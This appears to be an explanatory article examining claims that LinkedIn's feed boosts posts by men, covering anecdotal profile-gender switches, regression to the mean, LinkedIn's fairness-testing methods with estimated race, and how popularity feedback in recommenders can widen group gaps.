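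Using the same text rules out wording as the cause, but the accounts still differed in their networks and past engagement, and follower counts are a poor guide to the reach each should have had. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) studied 64,853 sets of identical posts by different authors on Bluesky, where users can publish their own ranked feeds. In 33 percent of the sets, one copy made a feed's top 50 while another did not. Authors whom a feed had not shown before tended to do worse. Even when the newcomer had more followers than the established author, the newcomer's copy ranked lower 74 percent of the time. Wang and Singhal did not study gender, but their results show that identical posts can rank very differently.

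Four accounts is also a very small sample. If the four posts had ranked in random order, both men's posts would have ranked above both women's one time in six.

### What else changed in the profile switches

In November, Megan Cornish, a mental health professional with more than 50,000 followers, set her gender to male for a week and reported 399 percent more views. She had also used ChatGPT to rewrite her headline, profile description and several older posts in what she considered a more masculine style. Others often left out these changes when retelling the story. The Job Insiders' *What happens when women pretend to be men on LinkedIn?* (2026) says she posted the "same content", but also lists more masculine language among her changes.

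Other members changed less, according to Sifted's *What women ‘bro-coding’ their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe’s tech industry* (2025), Hinchliffe's *Does white men’s content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (2025) and The Persistent's *We’ve Been Here Before*.

| Member | What she changed | Period | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender setting, profile text, wording of posts | One week | Views up 399% | Rosseinsky |
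| Lucy Ferguson | Name | 24 hours, compared with the previous seven days | Impressions up 818% | Hinchliffe |
| Nicole Ratcliffe | Gender setting, name, photo | 48 hours | Reach up, no figure | Rosseinsky |
| Rachel Maron | Pronouns, then gender setting | About two weeks | From under 150 impressions to 30,717 for the same content | Telford |
| Chelsea Ranger | Gender setting; kept name, pronouns and photo | Two weeks | Impressions up 914% | Sifted |
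| Jessica Doyle Mekkes | Gender setting only | Not stated | Impressions up 700% | The Persistent |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | Not stated | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | About three months | Impressions more than doubled | Rosseinsky |
| Cass Cooper | Profile presented as a White man's, then as a Black man's | As little as a day | Reach down, most as a Black man | Telford |

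Cooper, who is Black, had suspected that the White women's results would not hold for everyone. Her test was as short and uncontrolled as theirs, so it cannot show that race made the difference. The Washington Post also reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and found women and men who saw no meaningful change. According to Sifted, some men who switched to female reported a drop, and others reported little or no change. People with a dramatic result have more reason to post about it. If 1,000 members tried the switch and 5 percent happened to get twice their usual reach that week, there would be 50 success stories even if the switch did nothing.

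Rewording probably accounts for only a small part of Cornish's gain. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, compared 559,149 LinkedIn posts with others by the same people. They estimated that a post written entirely by AI would get about 16 percent more reactions and comments than one with no sign of AI. Posts twice as long got 24 percent more engagement, and posts with a link got 17 percent less. These are averages for engagement rather than impressions, and the researchers did not measure masculine style. One particular rewrite could therefore have had a larger effect, but a fivefold rise is far outside this range.

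How often the women posted also affects their reach, because someone who publishes five posts in the test week and two the week before will usually get more impressions in the test week. The published accounts generally omit the number of posts in each period. Timing is a particular problem for Ferguson's comparison, because one successful post can dominate a single day but not a whole week.

The tests themselves also attracted attention. Simone Bonnett added a fake mustache to her photo and a line to her profile saying she was "undercover for a gender bias test", according to The Persistent. Her contacts may well have stopped to look, and many people were already interested in posts about the trend that month. Cornish's account of her own experiment drew hundreds of comments.

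### Starting after a bad week

Chance can produce rises this large, especially when a test begins at a low point. Suppose a member gets 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 5,000 impressions each week at random, with equal probability, whatever her gender setting. Her average is 2,000. If she switches after a week with 500 impressions, the next week's figure will be 300 percent higher on average, and it has a one-in-four chance of being 900 percent higher. If she switches after a week with 5,000, it will be 60 percent lower on average. This effect is called regression to the mean: unusually high or low results tend to be followed by results closer to the average.

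Reporting changes as percentages adds to the illusion, because a rise has no upper limit while a fall can't exceed 100 percent. In this example, members who switched after a randomly chosen week would report an average rise of 93 percent. Real results on LinkedIn are even more uneven. In the sample that Wu and colleagues collected, the median post had 66 reactions and 5 comments, while the top 1 percent had at least 5,074 reactions and comments combined.

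Several of the women started from a low point. Upworthy reports that Cornish had worried about her reach for months and had sorted her 46 best posts of the year by date to find when it fell. She then rewrote posts that had done badly, and such posts would tend to do better on a second try anyway. Maron also reposted material that had drawn very few impressions.

One bad week is a weaker explanation for longer slumps. Ratcliffe's reach had been falling for about a year, as had that of Kamales Lardi, a consultant whose impressions rose 421 percent within days of her switch. Ayling changed her setting in the summer, forgot about it within a day and checked her figures only when the trend took off in November, so she can't have posted differently because of the test. But many other things can change in three months, and she might never have mentioned the switch if her numbers had been flat.

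### LinkedIn's reply

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, replied on November 20, 2025 in a blog post called "Putting members first", according to RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts*. She wrote that LinkedIn's algorithm and AI systems do not use age, race, gender or other demographic information as a signal to determine the visibility of posts. They use hundreds of other signals, including a member's position, industry, network and activity.

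Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?* quotes more of the reply. According to the reply, LinkedIn's teams had tested several of the members' posts and comparisons and found that engagement differed between posts, but that gender, pronouns and other demographic information had not influenced distribution. Jain argued that a side-by-side snapshot of posts with unequal reach "doesn't automatically imply unfair treatment or bias", and that the volume of posts had also grown, increasing competition for attention. She said LinkedIn runs internal tests to check whether it systematically ranks one group of creators below another, and whether one group of viewers gets a worse feed. A spokesperson told reporters that changing the gender on a profile does not affect how its content appears in search or the feed.

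Jain is right about snapshots, for the reasons above. Her claim about distribution is harder to assess because LinkedIn did not publish how many posts its teams tested, how they tested them or how large any differences were. Social Media Today took the internal checks as a sign that LinkedIn could adjust a group's reach if it wanted to. LinkedIn may be able to, but a company has to record gender to check for disparities, and recording it doesn't mean that the ranking uses it.

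### A gap without a gender input

A feed can disadvantage women without using the gender setting. LinkedIn's own paper *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparable case in People Also Viewed, a panel that suggests profiles related to the one a member is viewing. The panel's model did not use gender, but it underestimated women, who formed more connections than men with the same score. The gap was 13.3 percent by the team's measure. Adding a broad set of other information about members reduced it only to 13.1 percent, and the best method that ignored gender reduced it to 10.7 percent. Adjusting the scores separately for women and men removed the gap in offline tests. In a live test, it narrowed the gap and raised clicks and other actions on profiles by 2 percent.

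The panel recommends people, so these figures do not apply to posts in the feed. They do show that leaving gender out does not guarantee equal treatment, and that correcting an error may require using gender. For creators in the feed, the team adopted the standard behind Yu and Saint-Jacques's outcome test, which does not detect viewers' prejudice. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that the standard may preserve existing inequality and leave that problem to product design changes.

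Proxies for gender could enter the feed through several inputs. Telford reports that by August 2025 LinkedIn had added large language models to the systems that classify and distribute posts. The newsletter ByteByteGo (2026) describes how LinkedIn turns data about the post, its author and its engagement counts into text for such a model. Topic and job title can be related to gender, and language models may prefer some writing styles to others. Hinchliffe points out that signals such as position and network would also carry over men's advantages in business. According to *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026), LinkedIn has more recently described a model that uses numerical summaries of text to recommend posts from people a viewer does not follow.

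Viewers' reactions could also create a gender gap in reach. PPC Land reports that by 2026, LinkedIn's ranking model drew on more than 1,000 of a member's past interactions. About 57 percent of LinkedIn's users are men. If everyone engaged with 5 percent of posts by their own gender and 4 percent of posts by the other, women's posts would average 4.43 percent engagement and men's 4.57 percent, a relative gap of about 3 percent. The gap could widen if the model promotes posts that already get more engagement, but it would start out much smaller than the increases in reach that women reported after changing their profile gender.

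None of these routes explains a jump after a change to the gender setting alone. Other members don't see the setting, and the woman's style, subjects and network stay the same. The results from Ranger, Taylor and Doyle Mekkes therefore suggest either that LinkedIn's systems respond to the setting, which the company denies, or that chance, timing or posting habits caused the jumps. Even if every jump was due to chance, women might still get less exposure than men for comparable posts.

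### A controlled test

To isolate the effect of the gender setting, researchers could recruit several hundred women who post regularly and pair them by follower count and recent impressions. Each pair would prepare posts on the same subjects, of similar length and with no mention of the experiment. Researchers would then pick one woman from each pair at random and change her gender setting to male, leaving everything else alone. Software would publish both women's posts on the same schedule, so neither could post more often once she knew whether her setting had changed. Regression to the mean would affect both groups about equally. A parallel trial with men could test whether switching to female reduces reach.

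The researchers would have to choose the main outcome before the trial, such as the average logarithm of impressions per post after seven days. Using the logarithm limits the influence of a single viral post. If chance typically doubles or halves an account's result, the trial would need about 230 accounts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent effect. Ten accounts per group would be enough to show a fivefold effect clearly.

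They would also need to count accounts rather than posts as independent observations. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) pooled hourly records of videos about Israel and Palestine and found a highly significant difference in reach between the two sides (p = 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷). When it compared accounts instead, the difference was close to zero (p = 0.81).

Other groups in the trial could change only the wording, or the visible name and photo, much as Evsyukova and colleagues varied the photos on more than 400 fictitious profiles. Separate records of impressions and engagement would help to identify the cause:

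| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gender setting alone changes impressions | LinkedIn's systems respond to the setting, directly or indirectly |
| A male name and photo raise engagement per impression, and impressions rise later | Viewers favor men, and the ranking learns from them |
| Masculine wording raises impressions equally for male and female profiles | The ranking or viewers favor the style, whoever uses it |
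| No change has a detectable effect | Any effect is too small for the trial to detect |

As of early December 2026, researchers had not published a controlled trial of this kind, and LinkedIn had not released impressions by gender. The company could test the gender setting without volunteers by scoring the same posts twice, changing only the gender. It could also let outsiders compare the reach of women's and men's posts without giving them members' records. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which outside researchers analyzed impression data from 70 million LinkedIn feed rankings. They sent their queries to LinkedIn and received only totals, with random noise added to protect privacy. The published results cover industries rather than gender. Technology, finance and law had two to three times the share of LinkedIn posts that they had of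 US jobs.

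## LinkedIn's test for racial bias without stored race data

Members can set a gender on their LinkedIn profiles, as the women in the tests did, but few have told the company their race. About 6 percent of US members have done so in a voluntary survey called Self-ID, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, June 2026). The paper, based on work done at LinkedIn, describes a system that tests for racial bias without assigning a race to anyone.

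A test limited to survey respondents would give senior people too much weight. Among respondents, 34.6 percent of White members and 33.4 percent of Black members held senior roles, compared with 23.3 and 21.9 percent in a random sample of US members for whom LinkedIn estimated race.

LinkedIn tried to correct the survey statistically. The corrected results showed the right direction of bias, but their estimates of its size were unreliable, and each AI system tested needed a new correction. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) also describes a plan to infer race from the affiliations that members express. LinkedIn dropped it because affiliations can be misleading and the company did not want to assign anyone a race.

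### Estimating race from a surname and a place

The system relies on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each US race or ethnicity category. Health researchers developed the method, and US regulators later used it to look for discrimination in lending. It applies Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) / the sum of this product over all groups

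The surname probability comes from a census table of common surnames. P(place | group) is the share of the group that lives in that place. The example below uses invented figures and assumes the member belongs to one of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability based on surname | 55% | 45% |
| Share of the whole group living in her area | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Surname probability × relative weight of the area | 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 | 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 |
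| Final probability | 1.10 / 1.55 = 71% | 0.45 / 1.55 = 29% |

Someone in group A is twice as likely as someone in group B to live in her area, but the area can still have more residents from group B. If group B is five times as large nationally, the area has two residents from group A for every five from group B. The surname probability already reflects group B's greater size, so multiplying it by the local population mix would count that size twice.

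Location can outweigh a distinctive name. In a table of mock estimates by Badrinarayanan and colleagues, a person named Washington in a Puerto Rican ZIP code has a 90.5 percent probability of being Hispanic and an 8.4 percent probability of being Black.

BISG assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live, which is not quite true. Badrinarayanan and colleagues give the example of Asian Americans named Kim, who are more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than elsewhere. LinkedIn uses 2010 census tables, six racial categories and areas based on ZIP codes. When Osoba and colleagues checked the estimates against the survey, adding first names barely helped. Leaving out location slightly improved the overall fit but gave worse estimates for smaller groups, so LinkedIn kept both surname and location. This check covers only the 6 percent who responded to the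 survey.

### Group averages without labels

An analyst would normally label each member and then average an outcome within each group. LinkedIn instead counts every member partly toward every group:

average for group j = sum of (probability of being in j × outcome) / sum of (probability of being in j)

Each sum includes all members. The woman in the example counts as 0.71 of a member of group A and 0.29 of a member of group B. This avoids treating a 71 percent probability as a certainty, but the averages can still understate the difference between groups.

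Suppose LinkedIn has 1,000 members like her and 1,000 with the probabilities reversed. Members of group A actually average 80 impressions and members of group B average 100, regardless of surname or location. The 1,000 who are probably in group A average 85.8 impressions, because 29 percent of them are actually in group B. The other 1,000 average 94.2. The formula gives 88.2 for group A and 91.8 for group B, so it measures a gap of 3.5 impressions when the real gap is 20. If the estimates were 95 percent certain, the measured gap would be 16.2.

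Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They call estimates that are spread across several groups "diffuse" and warn that measured gaps will be closer to zero in a population with many such estimates.

### How two teams combine their data

Two LinkedIn teams carry out each test. The responsible AI team prepares the race probabilities, and the product team that runs the AI system holds the outcomes, such as whether members responded to a recommendation. Neither team can see a named member's race estimate and outcome together.

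The responsible AI team first adds noise to the survey answers. Software keeps each answer with 94.74 percent probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five categories at random, so nobody who sees a record can be sure it is what the member said. The team then combines these answers with the BISG estimates and slightly lowers the highest probabilities, because survey answers would otherwise appear as certainties and stand out from the estimates.

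| Step | What it hides, and from whom |
|---|---|
| The responsible AI team encrypts member IDs and race probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy | Race probabilities, from the product team |
| The product team adds its own encryption to these IDs, shuffles the records and returns them | Which members are in the product team's data, from the responsible AI team |
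| The product team encrypts its own IDs and outcomes and sends them over | Outcomes, from the responsible AI team |
| The responsible AI team adds its encryption to those IDs, matches the two sets of records and deletes the IDs | Which record belongs to which member, from both teams |
| The responsible AI team decrypts the race probabilities and uses them to weight the outcomes, which stay encrypted | Individual outcomes, from the responsible AI team |
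| The product team decrypts only the combined results | Individual race probabilities, from the product team |

The teams can match doubly encrypted IDs because the result is the same whichever team encrypts first. They can calculate averages because the encryption used for outcomes allows addition and multiplication by known numbers without decryption.

The noise alone would be weak protection, because at LinkedIn's setting a recorded category can be up to 90 times as likely under one true answer as under another. LinkedIn therefore also deletes member-level data and encryption keys after use, sets minimum group sizes and requires legal approval. Badrinarayanan and colleagues add that members can opt out. These measures limit what a curious employee could learn, but they don't let outsiders check the results, since both teams work for LinkedIn.

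Osoba and colleagues tested the encrypted calculation on 40,000 artificial lists with known answers. Every result was within 0.0003 of the correct value, which is good evidence that the encryption does not distort the arithmetic. However, they made the race probabilities in these lists unrelated to the outcomes, so the test could not show how much uncertain race estimates would shrink a real gap.

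### Comparing neighbors in a ranked list

LinkedIn's main creator-side test is the listwise outcome test (LOT), which Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu developed in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021). If a ranking puts the items with the best expected outcomes first, each item should on average do at least as well as the one directly below it, whatever groups they belong to. If items from group B regularly do better than the group A items directly above them, swapping these pairs would improve the list, so the ranking has placed group B too low.

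LOT(A, B) = average of (outcome of the higher item − outcome of the item directly below), over neighboring pairs with A above B

A negative result indicates that the ranking underrates group B. Comparing neighbors is enough, because if rank 1 does at least as well as rank 2, and rank 2 does at least as well as rank 3, then rank 1 does at least as well as rank 3. When group membership is uncertain, each pair's weight is the probability that the higher item belongs to A times the probability that the lower one belongs to B. Here is an invented list of three items:

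| Rank | Outcome | Probability of group A | Probability of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 70% | 30% |

From rank 1 to rank 2, the difference in outcome is −0.1, with a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. From rank 2 to rank 3, it is 0.3, with a weight of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. LOT(A, B) is therefore (−0.072 + 0.018) / 0.78, or about −0.07, which suggests that the ranking underrates group B. If the analyst knew that the items belonged to A, B and A, in that order, the result would be −0.10. LOT(B, A) is 0.29, which does not suggest that the ranking underrates group A. A single list is too little evidence to establish bias, so LinkedIn averages over many lists and repeatedly resamples the data to estimate the uncertainty.

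Roth and colleagues tried the method on InstaJob, the job-notification algorithm that Yu and Saint-Jacques had found to underestimate men. They ranked the top 11 candidates for about 193,000 jobs by InstaJob's scores. At all ten positions where they compared women with the men one place below, the men did better on average, and the difference was statistically significant at eight. The scores showed the same bias, which suggests that the test can find a real problem using only the order of a list, group membership and outcomes.

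The test can still miss a small bias. Suppose a ranking subtracts 0.02 from the expected outcome of every item from group B. Some B items then rank below slightly worse A items. But many other A items rank above B items because they are much better, and these pairs can keep the average positive. Long lists make small biases easier to detect because neighboring items are closer in quality.

Position can also hide bias. Suppose a post from group A ranks first and gets 60 clicks, while a post from group B ranks second and gets 55. The order looks right, but if moving up one place raises clicks by 20 percent, the second post would have received 66 clicks at the top. Roth and colleagues show how to correct for this when an experiment has measured the effect of position. The formula in Osoba and colleagues' paper has no such correction, so the test may miss some under-ranking unless LinkedIn adjusts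 the outcomes beforehand.

Like LinkedIn's earlier outcome test, LOT also cannot detect prejudice among users, because it takes their responses as its standard.

### LinkedIn's two results

Osoba and colleagues report results for two AI systems LinkedIn uses. To test the one that ranks members, they combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a "historically marginalized" group and compared it with everyone else. Using LOT, they found no statistically significant under-ranking or over-ranking of this group in the top six ranks.

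The other system recommends items to members, which the paper later identifies as jobs. The researchers tested whether it was fair to viewers. They scored how well the system ordered items for each viewer, giving more credit for relevant items near the top, and compared the average scores across all six race and ethnicity categories. They found no statistically significant difference at 96 percent confidence.

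The paper does not describe either result as a measurement of creators' reach in the feed. A ranking of members might affect who gets noticed, but it differs from a ranking of posts, and useful job recommendations for Black viewers do not show how many people see Black members' posts. The results therefore do not answer the question about race that Cass Cooper's profile test raised.

Readers also cannot tell how large a disparity LinkedIn could have missed, because Osoba and colleagues publish neither the estimated differences nor their confidence intervals. For the job recommendations, LinkedIn looked for groups whose confidence intervals did not overlap, which is a stricter standard than testing the difference directly. For example, if two groups had average scores of 100 and 105, each with a standard error of 1.5, their 95 percent intervals would overlap (97.1 to 102.9 and 102.1 to 107.9),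 but a direct test of independent averages would find the difference significant (p = 0.02). LinkedIn's intervals also leave out uncertainty in the race estimates.

Oddly, in the job results, every group scored below 80 percent of the average for the system's full test data. The researchers think geography is the likely cause, because they had to exclude people outside the United States and residents of some US states with stricter privacy laws. The comparison between groups may still be sound for the members they included but may not apply to those they excluded.

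### How errors in estimated race distort results

*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) shows how much errors in inferring race can matter in audits of online advertising. It studies a method in which an auditor targets two ads at the same audience and compares who receives each. The platform reveals only totals, so the auditor has to assemble an audience of people whose race is known or estimated.

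They applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record, labeling people Black or White when the probability exceeded 50 percent. Of those labeled Black, 47 percent were White and 3 percent belonged to other groups. Of those labeled White, 14 percent were Black.

Suppose an algorithm shows a job ad to 20 percent fewer Black people and 20 percent more White people than a neutral ad. In an audience that is half Black and half White, Black people would make up 40 percent of the job ad's viewers instead of 50 percent. With the North Carolina error rates, people labeled Black would make up about 47 percent, so the measured gap would be about 3 percentage points instead of 10.

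Imana and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, inference error always makes this kind of skew look smaller. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, an auditor who ignored the error missed reductions of roughly 8 to 26 percent in delivery to Black people, all of which would have been detectable with true race data. Adjusting for the known error rates made these reductions detectable. Using a stricter cutoff of 70 percent also helped by lowering the share of White people among those labeled Black to 38 percent, but the auditor had to discard people with less distinctive names.

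LinkedIn uses probabilities instead of labels, so these error rates don't transfer directly. But LOT depends on two uncertain group memberships at once. If each of two neighbors in a ranking has a 71 percent probability of belonging to their assigned group, and the errors are independent, the chance that both assignments are right is about 50 percent. Independence is doubtful because a ranking may put similar people next to each other. Osoba and colleagues say they don't know how large the resulting bias is.

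Errors in estimated race can exaggerate gaps between groups as well as shrink them. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared self-reported and estimated race in a study of car insurance prices in North Carolina. Mislabeling mixed the groups and tended to pull the estimates toward the majority's, but errors related to local income and racial composition could push them in either direction. *STRATA* (2025) cites Argyle and Barber's finding that BISG often misclassifies minorities in affluent neighborhoods as White. The people it labels Black may therefore be poorer than Black people in general. If poorer people also have smaller professional networks, a study of LinkedIn using these labels could overstate the exposure gap between Black and White members.

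Some errors also depend on gender. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out that BISG will tend to misclassify a woman who took the surname of a husband of another race. According to the paper, this error is likely to persist even with BIRDiE, a correction that assumes surnames are unrelated to the outcome after accounting for race, location and other recorded characteristics. A comparison of, say, Asian women with Asian men could then reflect marriage patterns as well as exposure.

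Combining groups can also hide disparities. If a ranking underrated Black members by 0.04 on LOT's scale and overrated an equal number of Hispanic members by 0.04, the result for the marginalized group would be zero. The test also could not detect a disparity between Asian and White members, because both were in the comparison group. Osoba and colleagues merged the groups because LOT needs many neighboring pairs of each kind, and six categories produce 30 ordered pairings of different groups instead of two. Merging them makes the test more sensitive to a bias that all the marginalized groups share and less sensitive to any other.

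The method is also tied to US data. *ℓBISG* (2026) notes that few settings have both a table of surnames by race and data on where each group lives. Even with such data, the US categories would fit Europe poorly. Osoba and colleagues point out that migration status, religion, and Roma or African descent matter to different degrees in different EU countries. The 1997 US standard that LinkedIn uses also has no separate category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. The 2024 revision adds one, which federal agencies must adopt by March 2029.

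TikTok and Instagram would have a more basic problem using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), because it needs a real surname and a US location and many creators there use only a handle.

### Meta's method and the outside analysis of LinkedIn's feed

Meta has also used BISG and paired it with a survey. Austin (2021) announced both approaches in *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*. Alao, Bogen and colleagues (2021) described them in more detail in *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race*, while Meta was still piloting them. In July 2022 Instagram began asking some US users their race or ethnicity in a survey run by the polling company YouGov.

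Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) describes a survey in which YouGov knew the answers but not which accounts they came from, while Meta knew only who had responded. YouGov split each answer into encrypted fragments and distributed them among outside institutions, including Northeastern University, Texas Southern University and the University of Central Florida. No institution could read an answer from its own fragment. Meta could send the institutions encrypted measurements, such as a model's scores for the respondents, and receive a total for each group with random noise added.

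Meta's system differs from LinkedIn's in who has to be trusted. LinkedIn keeps everything in-house and adds noise to the survey answers at the start, whereas Meta relies on outside institutions and adds noise to the totals at the end. Osoba and colleagues argue that adding noise earlier protects individuals better. Meta's survey avoids the errors of inferring race from surnames, but like LinkedIn's, it is limited by people choosing whether to answer. The outside institutions protect respondents from Meta, but Meta still decides what to measure and whether to publish the results.

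Meta said it could use the survey to find out whether content by people of certain races was "achieving disproportionate reach". That would directly measure exposure disparity, but the announcement contains no results.

Meta's published figures concern advertising. Under a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to narrow the difference between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who see it. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) says its system uses BISG to estimate the race and ethnicity of an ad's audience.

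Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked the results, reported in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) that Meta had met its targets between May and August 2023. Among housing ads with at least 300 impressions, 80.1 percent had a difference of no more than 10 percent by estimated race, against a target of 74.0 percent. Using artificial data, Guidehouse also found that the results were sensitive to the probability cutoff Meta used to assign people to a group. It accepted Meta's cutoff of 50 percent because other researchers and regulators use it. Using the same cutoff, Imana and colleagues found that half of the people labeled Black were not Black.

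The closest precedent for LinkedIn's feed itself is Wagh and colleagues' remote analysis of 70 million ranking events, which covered 18 industry categories rather than race. Technology, finance and law were overrepresented among posts, but people who work in those industries may be more likely to join LinkedIn and post, so the result does not show that the algorithm favored them.

Working remotely also made the analysis difficult. LinkedIn gave the researchers artificial practice data with few extreme values. The real data had many, so the researchers had to revise their analysis repeatedly without being able to see the data. Viral posts would cause the same difficulty in a study of creators' reach.

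LinkedIn could combine the two approaches by using its encrypted system to estimate exposure by race. The system can average any number attached to a member, including impressions, and Osoba and colleagues used it to estimate the share of senior members in each group. LinkedIn would also need to report how uncertain its race estimates were, because with the probabilities in the impressions example, a 20 percent gap in reach would appear to be less than 4 percent.

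## How a recommender that ignores group can widen a gap

LinkedIn's tests compare groups at one moment. A gap too small to detect in a single ranking can still grow over time through popularity feedback, even if the feed ignores ethnicity and gender.

### A one-point preference that compounds

Suppose two groups of creators, A and B, make equally good videos and start with 100 followers each. The feed gives each group exposure in proportion to its followers. Of the viewers who see a video, 10 percent follow the creator if she belongs to group A and 9 percent if she belongs to group B. In any short period,

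A's new followers / B's new followers = (10 / 9) × (A / B)

The 10/9 comes from the viewers and the A/B from the feed. If growth is treated as continuous, adding up the periods gives

A / 100 = (B / 100)^(10/9)

so A's growth factor is B's raised to the power 10/9. When B has 1,000 followers, A has about 1,290. When B has 10,000, A has about 16,700. With equal exposure throughout, A would have had only 11,100 by then. The viewers' preference alone therefore gives A a lead of 11 percent, and the feedback raises it to 67 percent.

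In the model, nobody unfollows, the supply of new viewers never runs out and the preference never changes. Exposure also rises in exact proportion to followers, and the result depends heavily on this last assumption.

| Exposure is proportional to | A's followers when B has 1,000 | A's followers when B has 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal exposure) | 1,100 | 11,100 |
| The square root of followers | 1,160 | 12,100 |
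| Followers | 1,290 | 16,700 |
| The square of followers | B never gets there | B never gets there |

A's lead levels off at about 23 percent under the square-root rule, but under the square rule A grows without limit while B stays below 1,000. A platform can therefore shrink the gap by weakening the link between past popularity and exposure, without changing anyone's attitudes.

### What remains when the preference goes

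If viewers stop favoring A once B has 10,000 followers, both groups then grow at the same percentage rate, and A keeps its 67 percent lead indefinitely. An auditor at that point would find unprejudiced viewers and a feed that ignores group, but also a large exposure disparity.

If viewers never had a preference, neither group would have an advantage on average, but chance could still separate them. Each new follower makes the next one slightly more likely to go to the same group. Starting from 100 followers each, about one run in 20 would eventually leave one group with at least 32 percent more followers than the other. Starting from one follower each, every final split would be equally likely, from an even one to one group having nearly all the followers.

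Individual creators start much closer to the second case. Ionescu, Pagan and Hannák (2023), in *Individual Fairness for Social Media Influencers*, therefore measure fairness both in advance, by a creator's prospects, and afterward, by the actual result. Jaoua and colleagues note that popularity-based recommendations can be fair in advance and still leave any given creator with a low chance of a fair result. A gap between two successful creators is thus weak evidence of bias, but chance alone would not repeatedly put the same group behind.

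### Homophily and unequal group size

Now suppose that viewers in both groups prefer creators from their own group, following 10 percent of those they see from their own group and 9 percent from the other. If the groups have equal numbers of viewers, the preferences cancel out. If 80 percent of viewers belong to group A, the same bias on both sides puts B's creators at a disadvantage, because most viewers favor A's. A's creators gain followers at an average rate of 9.8 percent and B's at 9.2 percent, so when B has 10,000 followers, A has about 13,500.

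More homophily doesn't always mean a larger loss. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2017), in *Visibility of minorities in social networks*, simulated a growing network in which a fifth of the members belonged to a minority. Each newcomer picked contacts with a probability proportional to

homophily factor × the contact's existing connections

The factor is h for someone from the newcomer's own group and 1 − h for anyone else, so h = 0.5 means no preference. The minority's disadvantage in gaining connections grew until h reached about 0.8, where newcomers are four times as likely to pick someone from their own group as an equally connected person from the other. The disadvantage shrank at higher values of h, and at h = 1, where the groups never mix, the minority again had its proportionate share of connections.

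*Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022) explains that at intermediate levels of homophily, majority members choose each other because they prefer their own group, while minority newcomers also choose majority members because they are more popular. Under complete separation, minority newcomers can choose only other minority members.

### Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau's glass ceiling

In *Homophily and the Emergence of a Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, Avin, Keller and colleagues proved which conditions produce such a gap at the top of a network. In their model, newcomers pick contacts in proportion to popularity. They accept anyone from their own group and accept someone from the other group with probability ρ. If they reject someone, they pick again. If the minority is 20 percent of the population and ρ = 0.5, newcomers eventually choose minority members only about 13 percent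 of the time.

The shortfall is worse among the most popular members. Avin and colleagues say a network has a glass ceiling when, as it grows, the ratio of minority to majority members above a rising popularity threshold falls toward zero. Their theorem requires a minority, homophily and a preference for popular contacts. The effect disappears if any of these is missing, although for the preference for popular contacts they prove this only for a version of the glass ceiling based on the squares of members' connection counts.

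In 2018, Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau added a recommender to this model. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) explains that some connections still form without the recommender, while others come from a random walk of length two. The walk goes from a member to one of their contacts and then to one of that person's contacts, much like a "people you may know" feature. Members with many connections lie on many such paths, so the walk favors them without using any information about their group.

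In both versions, the proportion of members with k connections falls roughly as k^(−β), and a larger β means fewer very popular members. Stoica (2023), in *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks*, states the result as

β(minority, with recommendations) > β(minority) > 3 > β(majority) > β(majority, with recommendations)

The result holds for any minority below half the population and any ρ strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that without recommendations the exponents were 3.2 for the minority and 2.8 for the majority. The ratio of minority to majority members above a popularity threshold would then fall by a factor of 2.5 with each tenfold rise in the threshold. If recommendations moved the exponents to 3.3 and 2.7, the ratio would fall by a factor of 4 instead. A platform that compared only group averages could miss most of this difference.

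The researchers also ran two recommendation methods, Adamic-Adar and random walk, on data about likes and comments among 550,000 Instagram users, collected before the app had its own suggestion feature. Adamic-Adar scores pairs of users by the contacts they share. *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018) gives the main figures.

| Group of accounts | Women's share |
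|---|---|
| All users in the data | 54% |
| Likes or comments from at least 10 users | 48% |
| Recommended at least 10 times, Adamic-Adar | 36% |
| Recommended at least 10 times, random walk | 30% |
| Top 0.1% by recommendations, Adamic-Adar | 26% |
| Top 0.1% by recommendations, random walk | 28% |

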